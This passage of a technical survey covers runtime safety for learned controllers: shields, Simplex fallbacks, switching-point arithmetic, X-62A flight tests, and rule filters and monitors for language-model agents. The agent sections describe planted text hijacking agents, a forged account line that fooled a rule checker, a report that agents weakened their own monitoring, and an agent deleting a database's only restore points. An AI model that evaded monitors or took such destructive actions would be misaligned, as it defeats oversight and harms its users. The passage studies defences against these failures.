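A later paper, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), reports no violations and few overrides with the same approach. In its experiments, the shield overrode the indoor navigation policy less often than the outdoor one, even though the indoor policy had a smaller verified region. The number of overrides depends on how often the policy enters the unverified region and what actions it proposes there, so a smaller verified region does not necessarily mean more overrides.

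A verification-guided shield saves time during operation, but unlike an ordinary shield, it needs a new verification whenever the policy is retrained. In Particle World, verification took about two hours per policy.

### When the policy can try again

Some filters test each proposed action statistically, for example by running a few noisy simulations. If the policy proposes another action after each rejection, the risk of admitting a bad action grows. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a test wrongly admits a bad action 5% of the time, the chance that at least one bad action passes in ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After fifty tests, it is 92%.

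Even without a hostile policy, any system that generates many candidates and executes the first one to pass has this problem. The figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the errors always occur together, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, the risks of the individual tries sum to 50% after ten tries.

The filter should certify the whole set of admitted actions before it receives any proposal. Suppose the camera estimates a gap of 11.6 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, with an error bound of 0.8 m. The real gap is at least 10.8 m, and any braking rate of 1 m/s² or more is safe for the next tenth of a second. The filter admits exactly those rates. It can be wrong only if the camera's error exceeds the bound, which is equally likely whether the policy makes one proposal or fifty. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the policy to rank several actions, which is harmless for the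 same reason, since the shield determines the safe actions without using the ranking.

Wan and colleagues prove that this is the right quantity to control. Imagine the worst possible policy, one that knows the true state and picks a bad action whenever the filter admits one. Its probability of executing a bad action is exactly the probability that the admitted set contains one. Over a whole run, the probability of a violation is at most

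α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Here α_t is the maximum risk that the set of actions admitted at step t contains a bad one, and η is the risk of a design fault, such as the fallback failing under conditions its proof should have covered. With 1,000 steps at a risk of 0.00001 each and a design risk of 0.001, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, or 1.1%.

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps cover 100 seconds of driving. For an hour, or 36,000 steps, the same figures give a bound of 36.1%. It is better to bound the sensor error over the whole drive at once. If the error stays within its limits throughout the drive with probability 99%, and the filter computes the admitted set deterministically, the bound is 1% + 0.1% = 1.1% however many decisions the drive contains. But the 99% must hold whatever the policy does. A conformal bound calibrated on drives with one policy does not guarantee this, because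 another policy may bring the camera into situations where it makes larger errors.

Developers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety argument because, under the theorem, a worse policy causes more rejections and more use of the fallback but does not raise the bound. This holds only if the policy can reach the actuators solely through the check. A debugging interface that can command the brakes directly would break this condition, as would a rule that skips the check when the policy's reported confidence is high. The proof covers only a single filter, so separate filters for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

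### What a filter costs in performance

Adding a filter to a trained policy usually lowers its reward, because the policy never learned to act with the filter in place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, a task with a maximum return of 250. Their filter, which is related to model predictive shielding, searches for the smallest change to the policy's action that still leaves a safe sequence of actions available.

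| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, larger penalty | 211 | 211 |

The unfiltered policy's return of 222 includes reward earned on parts of the figure of eight that lay outside the permitted area, so it is not a fair target for the filtered policies. Among the policies that flew with the filter, those trained with it did better and flew more smoothly. A policy trained without the filter can keep proposing a forbidden action that the filter keeps correcting, which makes the controls jerk back and forth. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return from 264 to as much as 316, out of 375.

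In theory, a filter need not reduce return in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy trained and run with a perfect filter achieves as high a return as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter blocks only the actions that lead into the losing set, so the policy can still choose anything a safe policy could. In tests with a simulated robot car, a filter that simulated its fallback controller had no violations, and the return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered methods. A filter based only on a learned safety score had some violations.

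Real filters are rarely perfect. One built on the overly strict certificate p > 2v would make the car keep more distance than it needs, and training could not change that. Performance also depends on how the filter corrects actions. In the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing an unsafe action outright worked better than moving it to the nearest safe one or letting the policy choose only from safe actions.

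The fall from 214 to 31 shows how dependent a policy can become on its filter. If the filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action and the policy still receives the reward, training does not discourage unsafe proposals. Penalizing corrections reduces the dependence. With the larger penalty, the drone's average return was the same with and without the filter, but the drone still violated its limits when the filter was off.

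*CBF-RL* (2025) goes further and removes the filter after training. A humanoid robot whose policy was trained with a barrier-function filter and a matching reward avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This shows that a policy can learn much of what its filter enforces, but the filter's guarantee holds only while it is running. Developers who need that guarantee should train with the filter and keep it running afterward. Penalizing the policy for corrections is still worthwhile, because a policy that rarely needs correcting is less dangerous if the filter fails.

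## Building the fallback controller and setting the switching point

When an action filter finds no admissible action, or a monitor detects a violated assumption, another controller must take over. This *fallback controller* is simpler than the learned policy, so engineers can verify it separately. The *Simplex architecture* consists of an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback and a rule for switching between them.

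The Simplex architecture predates the learned controllers it now protects. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) credits it to Lui Sha, a University of Illinois computer scientist and co-author of the paper. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. If the new controller misbehaved, a simple, trusted one took over. A learned policy can take the place of the new controller because it also performs well but is hard to verify.

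### Why the policy needs no proof of its own

A fallback's *region of recovery* is the set of states from which it keeps the system safe indefinitely. If the car's fallback is full braking, this region contains every state outside the losing set, but a gentler fallback has a smaller region.

Engineers have to prove that the fallback, started anywhere in its region of recovery, keeps the system inside that region and never violates the safety requirement. They also have to prove that the switch comes early enough that the system is still inside the region when the fallback takes effect, whatever the policy does before then. Together, these two proofs establish safety by induction.

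The only fact this argument uses about the policy is that its commands cannot exceed what the engine and brakes can deliver. The policy can therefore take camera images as input, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof, as they can with an action filter. They still have to verify the fallback, the switch and the model of the car.

The switch must also work when the policy's software crashes or responds late. Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts. One part runs the neural network under ordinary Linux. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, reads the sensors the fallback needs, and sends the motor commands. In their first experiment, a network balanced a pendulum and had to return each command within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.98 milliseconds, so a late response was a realistic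 possibility. The monitor switches to the fallback when a response is missing.

### Calculating the car's switching point

The condition that makes a single decision safe also gives the switching point, if T now stands for the whole reaction time instead of one control period. Suppose that the sensor reading is up to 0.1 s old, the next check is up to 0.1 s away, and the brakes need 0.1 s to build up pressure. The total reaction time is then 0.3 s. In the worst case, the policy accelerates at A = 2 m/s² throughout. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the policy may keep control only if the gap exceeds

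vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) = 3 + 0.09 + 10.6²/10 = 14.3 m.

The monitor must also allow for measurement errors. If the true closing speed can be 0.3 m/s higher than the reading, the calculation has to use 10.3 m/s, which gives a switching point of 15.1 m. If the true gap can also be 0.5 m shorter than the reading, the switching point rises to 15.6 m.

| Allowance, added to those above it | Switching point at a measured 10 m/s |
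|---|---|
| None (full braking begins at once) | 10.0 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 s | 14.3 m |
| Speed error of 0.3 m/s | 15.1 m |
| Gap error of 0.5 m | 15.6 m |
| Wet road, with braking at 3 m/s² | 23.5 m |

The allowances for reaction time and measurement error add more than half to the braking distance, but they do not cover a wrong assumption about how hard the car can brake. On the wet road, the losing set at 10 m/s includes every gap up to 16.7 m, so switching at 15.6 m is too late. If the car's readings are exact and the policy lets it coast during the reaction time, it hits the car ahead at about 4.9 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed. A switching point of 23.5 m would be safe on both roads.

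### Computing the region in advance or during the drive

A single formula describes the car's region of recovery. Most machines have no such formula, and their engineers must decide when to compute the region.

If designers compute the region in advance, the monitor only has to check whether the current state lies inside it. But the region must then hold under all conditions the machine might meet, so it is small and the monitor switches to the fallback early. The alternative is *online reachability*, which runs the reachability analysis during operation. This is less cautious because it can use current conditions, but the computation has to finish within every control period.

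Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combine the two for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback is a standard rule that steers toward a point further along the path. Whether it can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so the verifier divides the robot's possible positions and headings into cells and computes, for each range of curvature, the cells from which the fallback can return to the path safely. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and accepts only cells that are safe for every curvature the robot may meet while it recovers. The check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a control period of 50 ms.

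The robot has two fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The policy may continue as long as either fallback could take over. In simulation, this let the robot drift 0.44 m from the path on average before a switch, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when it had only one fallback. The gain is small, but using both adds almost no computation.

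Jäger and colleagues tested the design by reversing the controller's steering for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot always stayed within 1 m of the path with the monitor predicting only one control period ahead. The same setting failed badly on the real robot, which has wheel slip and slower motors than the equations assume. The next table shows results from circular tracks of three curvatures, with each fallback alone and with both together.

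| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6–1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.4–0.7 m |

A longer prediction makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for errors in the model. Jäger and colleagues found a sufficient length by trial, so it is supported by tests rather than by the proof. They say a future proof should include wheel slip and motor delay.

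In a final test on an urban track, the main controller was a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver, without reinforcement learning. The monitor predicted 0.6 s ahead. Over three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path, and the fallback intervened about once per run, for 1.05 s at most. These results are good, but three runs are too few to show that 0.6 s is enough, and on the circular tracks only 0.75 s had worked in every case.

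### Handing control back

A monitor that uses the same limit to hand control to the fallback and to return it to the policy can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the fallback takes over at a gap of 15.5 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, and brakes fully at once. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 14.5 m and the closing speed is 9.5 m/s. The switching point at that speed is 14.3 m, so the policy regains control after a single decision. If it accelerates, the gap falls to 13.6 m while the switching point rises to 14.8 m, and the fallback takes over again. The proof still holds, but the repeated switching makes the ride unpleasant and wears out the brakes sooner.

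The usual solution is *hysteresis*, in which the condition for returning control to the learned controller is stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. The car's fallback could stay in charge until the closing speed reaches zero. From 10 m/s, this takes two seconds and leaves a gap of 5.5 m. A stricter condition keeps the better controller out of use for longer.

For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues compute a number that is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the estimated region of recovery. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control when it falls to 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is inside a smaller inner region around the path. During a recovery, they allow a change of fallback only if the new one has a shorter worst-case recovery time. Because the number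 of fallbacks is finite, these changes must eventually stop.

Sometimes a person should decide whether the policy can resume control. In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, which used a wheeled robot, an operator had to give confirmation after an emergency stop before the policy could drive again. This makes sense when the cause of the stop may still be present, because a monitor that measures only distances cannot detect whether the policy would repeat its mistake.

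### When stopping is not safe

The simplest fallback is to stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The car's fallback should brake only until the car matches the speed of the vehicle ahead, then follow at that speed.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a level 180-degree turn as the fallback for a jet that must stay within an area and between two altitudes. The turn takes the aircraft away from the boundary and keeps its altitude constant. Its radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft flying straight at the boundary must start to turn more than 2.4 km away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. A bank of 75 degrees would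 reduce the radius to 1.1 km, but the pilot would feel 3.9 g instead of 2 g.

Their system, called Guardrails, also avoids an abrupt switch. It repeatedly simulates the turn from the current state, finds the smallest safety margin h along the way, and blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how early the fallback begins to contribute. At the edge of the region of recovery, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. With β = 1 per metre, if the policy commands the car to coast, the car brakes at 0.4 m/s² at a margin of 2.5 m, 3 m/s² at 0.5 m, and 5 m/s² at zero.

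Jäger and colleagues object that two sensible commands can cancel out when mixed. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the blend may go straight ahead. In Guardrails, this cancellation cannot cause a violation as long as the model is correct, because the fallback's share reaches 100% at the edge of the region. Blending can still waste margin or leave the vehicle stuck between two options.

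Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight-control software. In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 ft and its ceiling of 22,700 ft. In another test, the load on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The simplified flight model doesn't include this overshoot, so limiting the commanded load was enough in the model. If 4 g had been a hard limit, the designers would have had to cap the commanded load somewhat lower.

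### Learned agents in a fighter jet

AI agents also flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023, as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes extensive reinforcement-learning training behind the company's contribution.

The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. This is a Simplex design in which the automatic fallback only has to keep the aircraft safe until the pilot takes over. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. The car's gap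 likewise keeps shrinking for two seconds after full braking begins. A switching rule has to trigger the fallback early enough to allow for this delay.

The flights also show that developers can change agents quickly when the safety argument does not depend on the policy. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to the magazine Aerospace America, engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. If the safety argument had depended on the agent's network, each new version would have needed a new proof, but the core system of safety trips stayed the same throughout.

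Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they could have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds, leaving a pilot very little time to react. Neither Kohler nor Aerospace America reports the number of automatic trips, so we can't tell how often the protection intervened or how often the agents approached a limit. Even 21 flights without any intervention would only put the rate below about 13% per flight with 95% confidence, and only if the software had stayed the same.

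More recent flights have given AI agents harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI-controlled X-62A, guided by an operational sensor, intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that a parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet.

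Test teams generally combine several protections. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned formation flight in which runtime software keeps a neural network from colliding with the lead aircraft. Safety trips add a second layer, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. These layers help most when they don't share a common cause of failure.

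### Shared sensors and late switches

The policy, the monitor and the fallback often use the same sensor. Suppose the car's only distance sensor reads 3 m too long. The monitor then switches at a true gap of 12.6 m instead of 15.6 m. If the policy coasts during the reaction time, the car collides at about 2 m/s. An independent second sensor would have revealed the error.

In Nesti and colleagues' wheeled robot, the policy, monitor and fallback controller all rely on the same lidar, so a fault could give all three wrong distances at once. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, drives the robot along a corridor using three lidar distances. As the robot nears an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, it began its emergency stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test,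 a simulated attacker doubled the policy's speed commands, and the robot still reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. Neither test included a faulty lidar.

A fallback can also start outside its region of recovery. The pendulum's monitor checks only the current state, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimated region was well inside the true one. The problem never occurred in their experiments. Their choice is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it leaves a gap in the inductive safety argument.

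### A safe state that defeats the mission

A car that stays stopped is safe but fails at its task. This kind of failure is harder to notice when the car keeps driving normally. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that received faulty route commands, which could make a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much of its remaining fuel.

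| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor that also predicts the mission | 73% | 59% |

Each row covers 108 runs. The Simplex system did not fail at its own task, but it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The mission monitor simulates several steps ahead and rejects a command if the mission could no longer succeed after it. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a policy trained by reinforcement learning completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with the Simplex system and 75% with the mission monitor.

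In all 30 runs where the mission monitor did not prevent failure, the fallback had already taken over. In 24 of them, the car also violated a driving-safety limit. The fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down, and the monitor starts it without checking that this will work from the current state. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures. The fallback needs to improve, and a better monitor would not help much here.

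### Too much caution

A very cautious switching point is easy to prove safe but may be impractical. Suppose a competent policy always brakes at 3 m/s² to stop 2 m behind the car ahead. At 10 m/s, it starts braking 18.7 m from that car. The dry-road switching rule never triggers the fallback here, but the wet-road rule would trigger it at 23.5 m, before the policy starts to brake. Drivers who experience this on every dry day have a reason to switch the protection off, and the proof doesn't cover cars without it.

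Designers are also tempted to shrink safety margins. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the robot's sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this by the policy's top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack raised that speed to 2 m/s. The robot did not crash, but one successful run is little evidence that the smaller zones are safe at the higher speed.

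More information can make a fallback less cautious. In an earlier design, Perception Simplex, a verified lidar program brakes for obstacles that the main neural network has missed. The program cannot recognise lanes, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues let the program use the network's lane detection, so it releases the accelerator instead of braking when the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane. In ten simulated runs with such an obstacle, the share of completed routes rose from 10% to 70%, with no collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected network crashed in all ten runs and both protected versions stopped in time.

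In another simulator, the lidar program reported the missed obstacle to the route planner before resorting to the brakes. The planner found a safe way past in 29 of 39 runs. This is the less risky of the two changes because the verified program still checks the new route.

Letting a verified program rely on an unverified network needs more justification. Bansal and colleagues prove that this reliance preserves the original guarantee if the borrowed output is correct and does not depend on the function under protection, here obstacle detection. If the borrowed output and obstacle detection are both wrong, the risk rises. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle alone causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the lidar program half the time. When both faults occur, their formula gives an accident probability of 20% for Perception Simplex,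 56% for the new version and 92% for no protection.

The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. In the simulated car, the same network detects lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so bad input could make both detections fail at once. Before relying on the lane information, a developer should measure how often the two fail together.

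## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools. It reads a file, sends an email or runs a command, then chooses its next call based on the result. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task, which is why much of the vocabulary used for the car still applies. The language model is the policy, its tool calls are the actions, and each call changes what the model observes next. The proofs about filters and fallbacks also carry over, unlike those about the network.

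### Why the model itself is out of reach

The obvious obstacle to verifying a language-model agent is its size. The transformers that were hard for verifiers to handle in the 2026 competition had about 70,000 parameters, and a language model with 70 billion parameters is a million times larger.

Even a much faster verifier would not help, because nobody has a useful formal specification of the agent's inputs, its environment or the property to prove. For the car, the input region was a box of gaps and closing speeds. An agent's input is text, and nobody has a formula for "all emails that contain a disguised instruction". There are also too many possible texts to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. The environment is just as hard to specify because it may include every file on a company's servers and the intentions of whoever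 wrote the last email. The requirement to "finish the task without doing anything the user would object to" also has no formal statement comparable to p > 0.

Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend proving properties of components and interfaces that are simple enough to specify. For an agent, the natural candidate is an action filter, the program that receives each proposed tool call and either runs or blocks it. The filter's proof does not depend on the policy's weights. As Wan and colleagues require of filters, the agent must still have no other route to its tools, and repeated proposals must not raise the risk. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring, so the surrounding software has to enforce the separation between agent and monitor.

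### One rule as an automaton

Take the rule that an agent may not send anything outside the company after it has read private data, unless a person approves. An automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, can enforce this rule with three states:

| State | Agent reads private data | Person approves a send | Agent proposes a send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Go to Private | No change | Allow |
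| Private | No change | Go to Approved | Block |
| Approved | Go to Private | No change | Allow once, then go to Private |

The filter allows every other call and stays in the same state.

Suppose the agent emails a public price list, reads the payroll file and then tries to email a summary. The filter allows the first email. Reading the payroll file moves the automaton to Private, so the filter blocks the second email. After that, each email needs its own approval from a person. Reading more private data cancels an unused approval, because the person did not know about that data when approving.

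The proof is by induction. The automaton is in Clean only if the agent has read no private data. It is in Approved only if a person has approved a send since the last private read and the agent has not yet used that approval. Both statements hold at the start, and each of the nine entries in the table preserves them. Sends execute only in Clean and Approved, so the rule holds for a run of any length, whatever the model proposes.

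This proof needs no model of the environment, because refusing a send action can never break the rule about private data. The losing set, meaning the states from which a violation is unavoidable, is therefore empty. The car's filter had to look ahead because a collision could already be unavoidable by the time it refused an action.

Looking ahead is necessary again when a rule also requires something to happen. For example, an agent that must book a trip within company policy could make a call that leaves no permitted booking available. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles such rules by solving a game between the agent and its tools, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did for shields. It blocks any call that would leave the agent with no compliant way to finish. It also stops the agent from ending the task while a required step is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls.

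### What the log leaves out

The proof covers labelled events, and the labels can be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the agent uses a shell command to copy the payroll file to report.txt without opening it, then uploads report.txt. If the log contains only "copy" and "upload", the automaton stays in Clean and allows the upload.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) closes this gap by labelling files as well as the agent. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and traces the command's requests to the operating system to work out which files the command read, wrote or sent. A copy inherits the sensitivity of its source, so Tether allows the upload of report.txt before the copy and blocks the same command afterwards. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them. This over-approximation can block harmless work,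 but it avoids missing the flows that Tether tracks.

Tether's rules are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An engineer can use Lean to prove, for example, that a policy allows no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. The proof assumes that the operating system works and that Tether has correctly inferred what each command did.

Many existing logs lack the information needed to check even a simple approval rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines five rules requiring earlier approval for risky actions such as payments and deletions, and applies them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to hijack an agent. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of the harmless runs. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message,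 at the start, so nobody could approve anything later, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

Using more of the history, by allowing payments to anyone who appeared in earlier account data, reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, though the share of attacks caught also fell, from 79% to 70%. But the history can be forged. One planted line that resembled an account entry reversed the verdict on 94% of the flagged banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues stopped this attack, without reducing detection or raising false alarms, by trusting only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made.

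Labelling can also fail because of simple programming mistakes. Their first program searched for the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it also matched the names of Slack tools.

Some harm doesn't show in any log field. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and deletes a directory called /backups/active/. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still in progress, but the directory holds the database's only current restore points. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to run it. A rule protecting that directory would have blocked the command, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. On R-Judge, a set of records in which most of the harm lies in content such as unsafe advice, the five approval rules flagged only 24% of unsafe records and 16% of safe ones.

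### Rule systems and their results

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a simple language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule is triggered before a bank transfer and, if the recipient is not a family member, prompts the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rule as a Python function, along with conditions the function must satisfy. A program verifier then proves that the code satisfies them.

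| System | Test | Unsafe behaviour | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot, ten kinds of hazard | Hazardous tasks completed: 0%, down from as much as 79% | Safe tasks completed: 54%, down from 59% |
| VeriGuard | Attacks on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful attacks: 0%, down from 52% | Tasks completed: 63%, up from 42% |
| Tether | Two coding benchmarks | All attacks within its scope blocked | Harmless runs blocked: 2.3% and 5.0% |
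| Five approval rules | AgentDojo recordings | Successful attacks flagged: 70% | Harmless runs flagged: 29% |

The perfect scores need careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. When a language model wrote the driving rules instead, they prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios.

VeriGuard's formal proof probably contributed little to its result. A language model that judged each action also reduced successful attacks to 0%, although the agent then completed only 40% of its tasks. In a test that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks reached 0% before the proof step was added. A language model extracts the facts that the proved function receives, so correct code can still reach a wrong decision if those facts are wrong.

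Tether does not cover attacks that break no data-flow rule, or interactions with background programs and databases, which it can block but not follow in detail. The two benchmarks contained 344 attacks. Even if all of them had been in scope, missing none of them would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.9%. This bound applies to attacks like those in the benchmarks, and a real attacker can look for different ones.

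Hand-written rules can also take effect too late, as the car example shows. One of AgentSpec's driving rules increases the following distance when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, every gap up to 10 m is in the losing set, so the rule takes effect only once a collision is unavoidable. At 15 m/s, the car needs 22.5 m to avoid a collision, and full braking from 10 m still ends in one at 11.2 m/s. AgentSpec could enforce a rule based on the margin just as easily, but someone has to derive that rule first.

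Later systems use more of the agent's history. *VIGIL* (2026) checks each rule against the whole run and makes each decision with one query to a logic solver. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) keeps a graph of which messages, calls and results may depend on one another. *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims, and decides within microseconds.

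MENTOR has been the clearest improvement over AgentSpec for tasks with a fixed procedure. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. MENTOR raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks. MENTOR also outperformed AgentSpec with open-weight models. A major reason is that MENTOR suggests a permitted next step, while agents that are only blocked often repeat the same call. The comparison did not include VeriGuard.

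The translation of written requirements into formal rules is a weak point in all these systems. MENTOR uses a strong language model to translate a company manual and tests the result on example runs, but these tests do not prove that the translation is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the guarantees of such systems depend on the supplied policy being correct.

Changing a correct permission policy is also risky. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the filter checks those permissions in that order. If an administrator extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A again. Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls allowed under the old permissions is still allowed under the new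 ones. Of 51 test changes, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe because it may allow new sequences, such as sending a second email after an administrator raises the limit from one to two.

### Where learned monitors help

A learned monitor can react to risks that nobody wrote a rule for. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; called Pro2Guard in earlier versions) tries to predict violations that AgentSpec would detect only at the last moment. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, with simplified states such as "stove on, agent outside the kitchen", and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In household tasks, asking the model to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced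 unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. The checks took less than 50 milliseconds.

ProbGuard's estimates describe the agent that produced the recordings, so unlike the automaton's proof, they may be wrong after retraining.

Other monitors use language models to judge what an action means. He and Yu send each proposed change to a panel of different models, which could in principle recognise that deleting the active backups is a mistake. In their tests on cloud-infrastructure changes, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. The panel added a median delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds. Text planted in a proposal can mislead the panel's models as well as the agent.

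Monitors can also read the model's internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) reports that Anthropic uses monitors in production that translate this activity into text, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, learned monitors are most useful as an addition to fixed rules. If a monitor can only add blocks to those the rules impose, its mistakes may interrupt work but won't weaken the rules' guarantees.

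### When the agent has to stop

The simplest fallback for a software agent is to refuse the call and end the task. Miculicich and colleagues compared this with less drastic responses, using VeriGuard and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 45% |
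| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 12% | 62% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63% |

Explaining the violation without blocking the call let some attacks through because the agent could still carry them out. Blocking the call and explaining the violation was as safe as ending the task and let the agent complete the most work.

Blocking a call can still leave a task half done. Suppose an agent changes a flight by cancelling the old booking and then buying a new ticket. If the filter allows the cancellation but blocks the purchase, the customer has no flight, even though neither decision broke a rule. The filter should check both calls before allowing either, or require the agent to secure the new seat first. Model predictive shielding follows the same principle.

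Stopping an agent can itself create a danger. In ProbGuard's household example, an agent puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. Halting it at the front door would leave the stove on, so the fallback has to turn the stove off before the agent stops.

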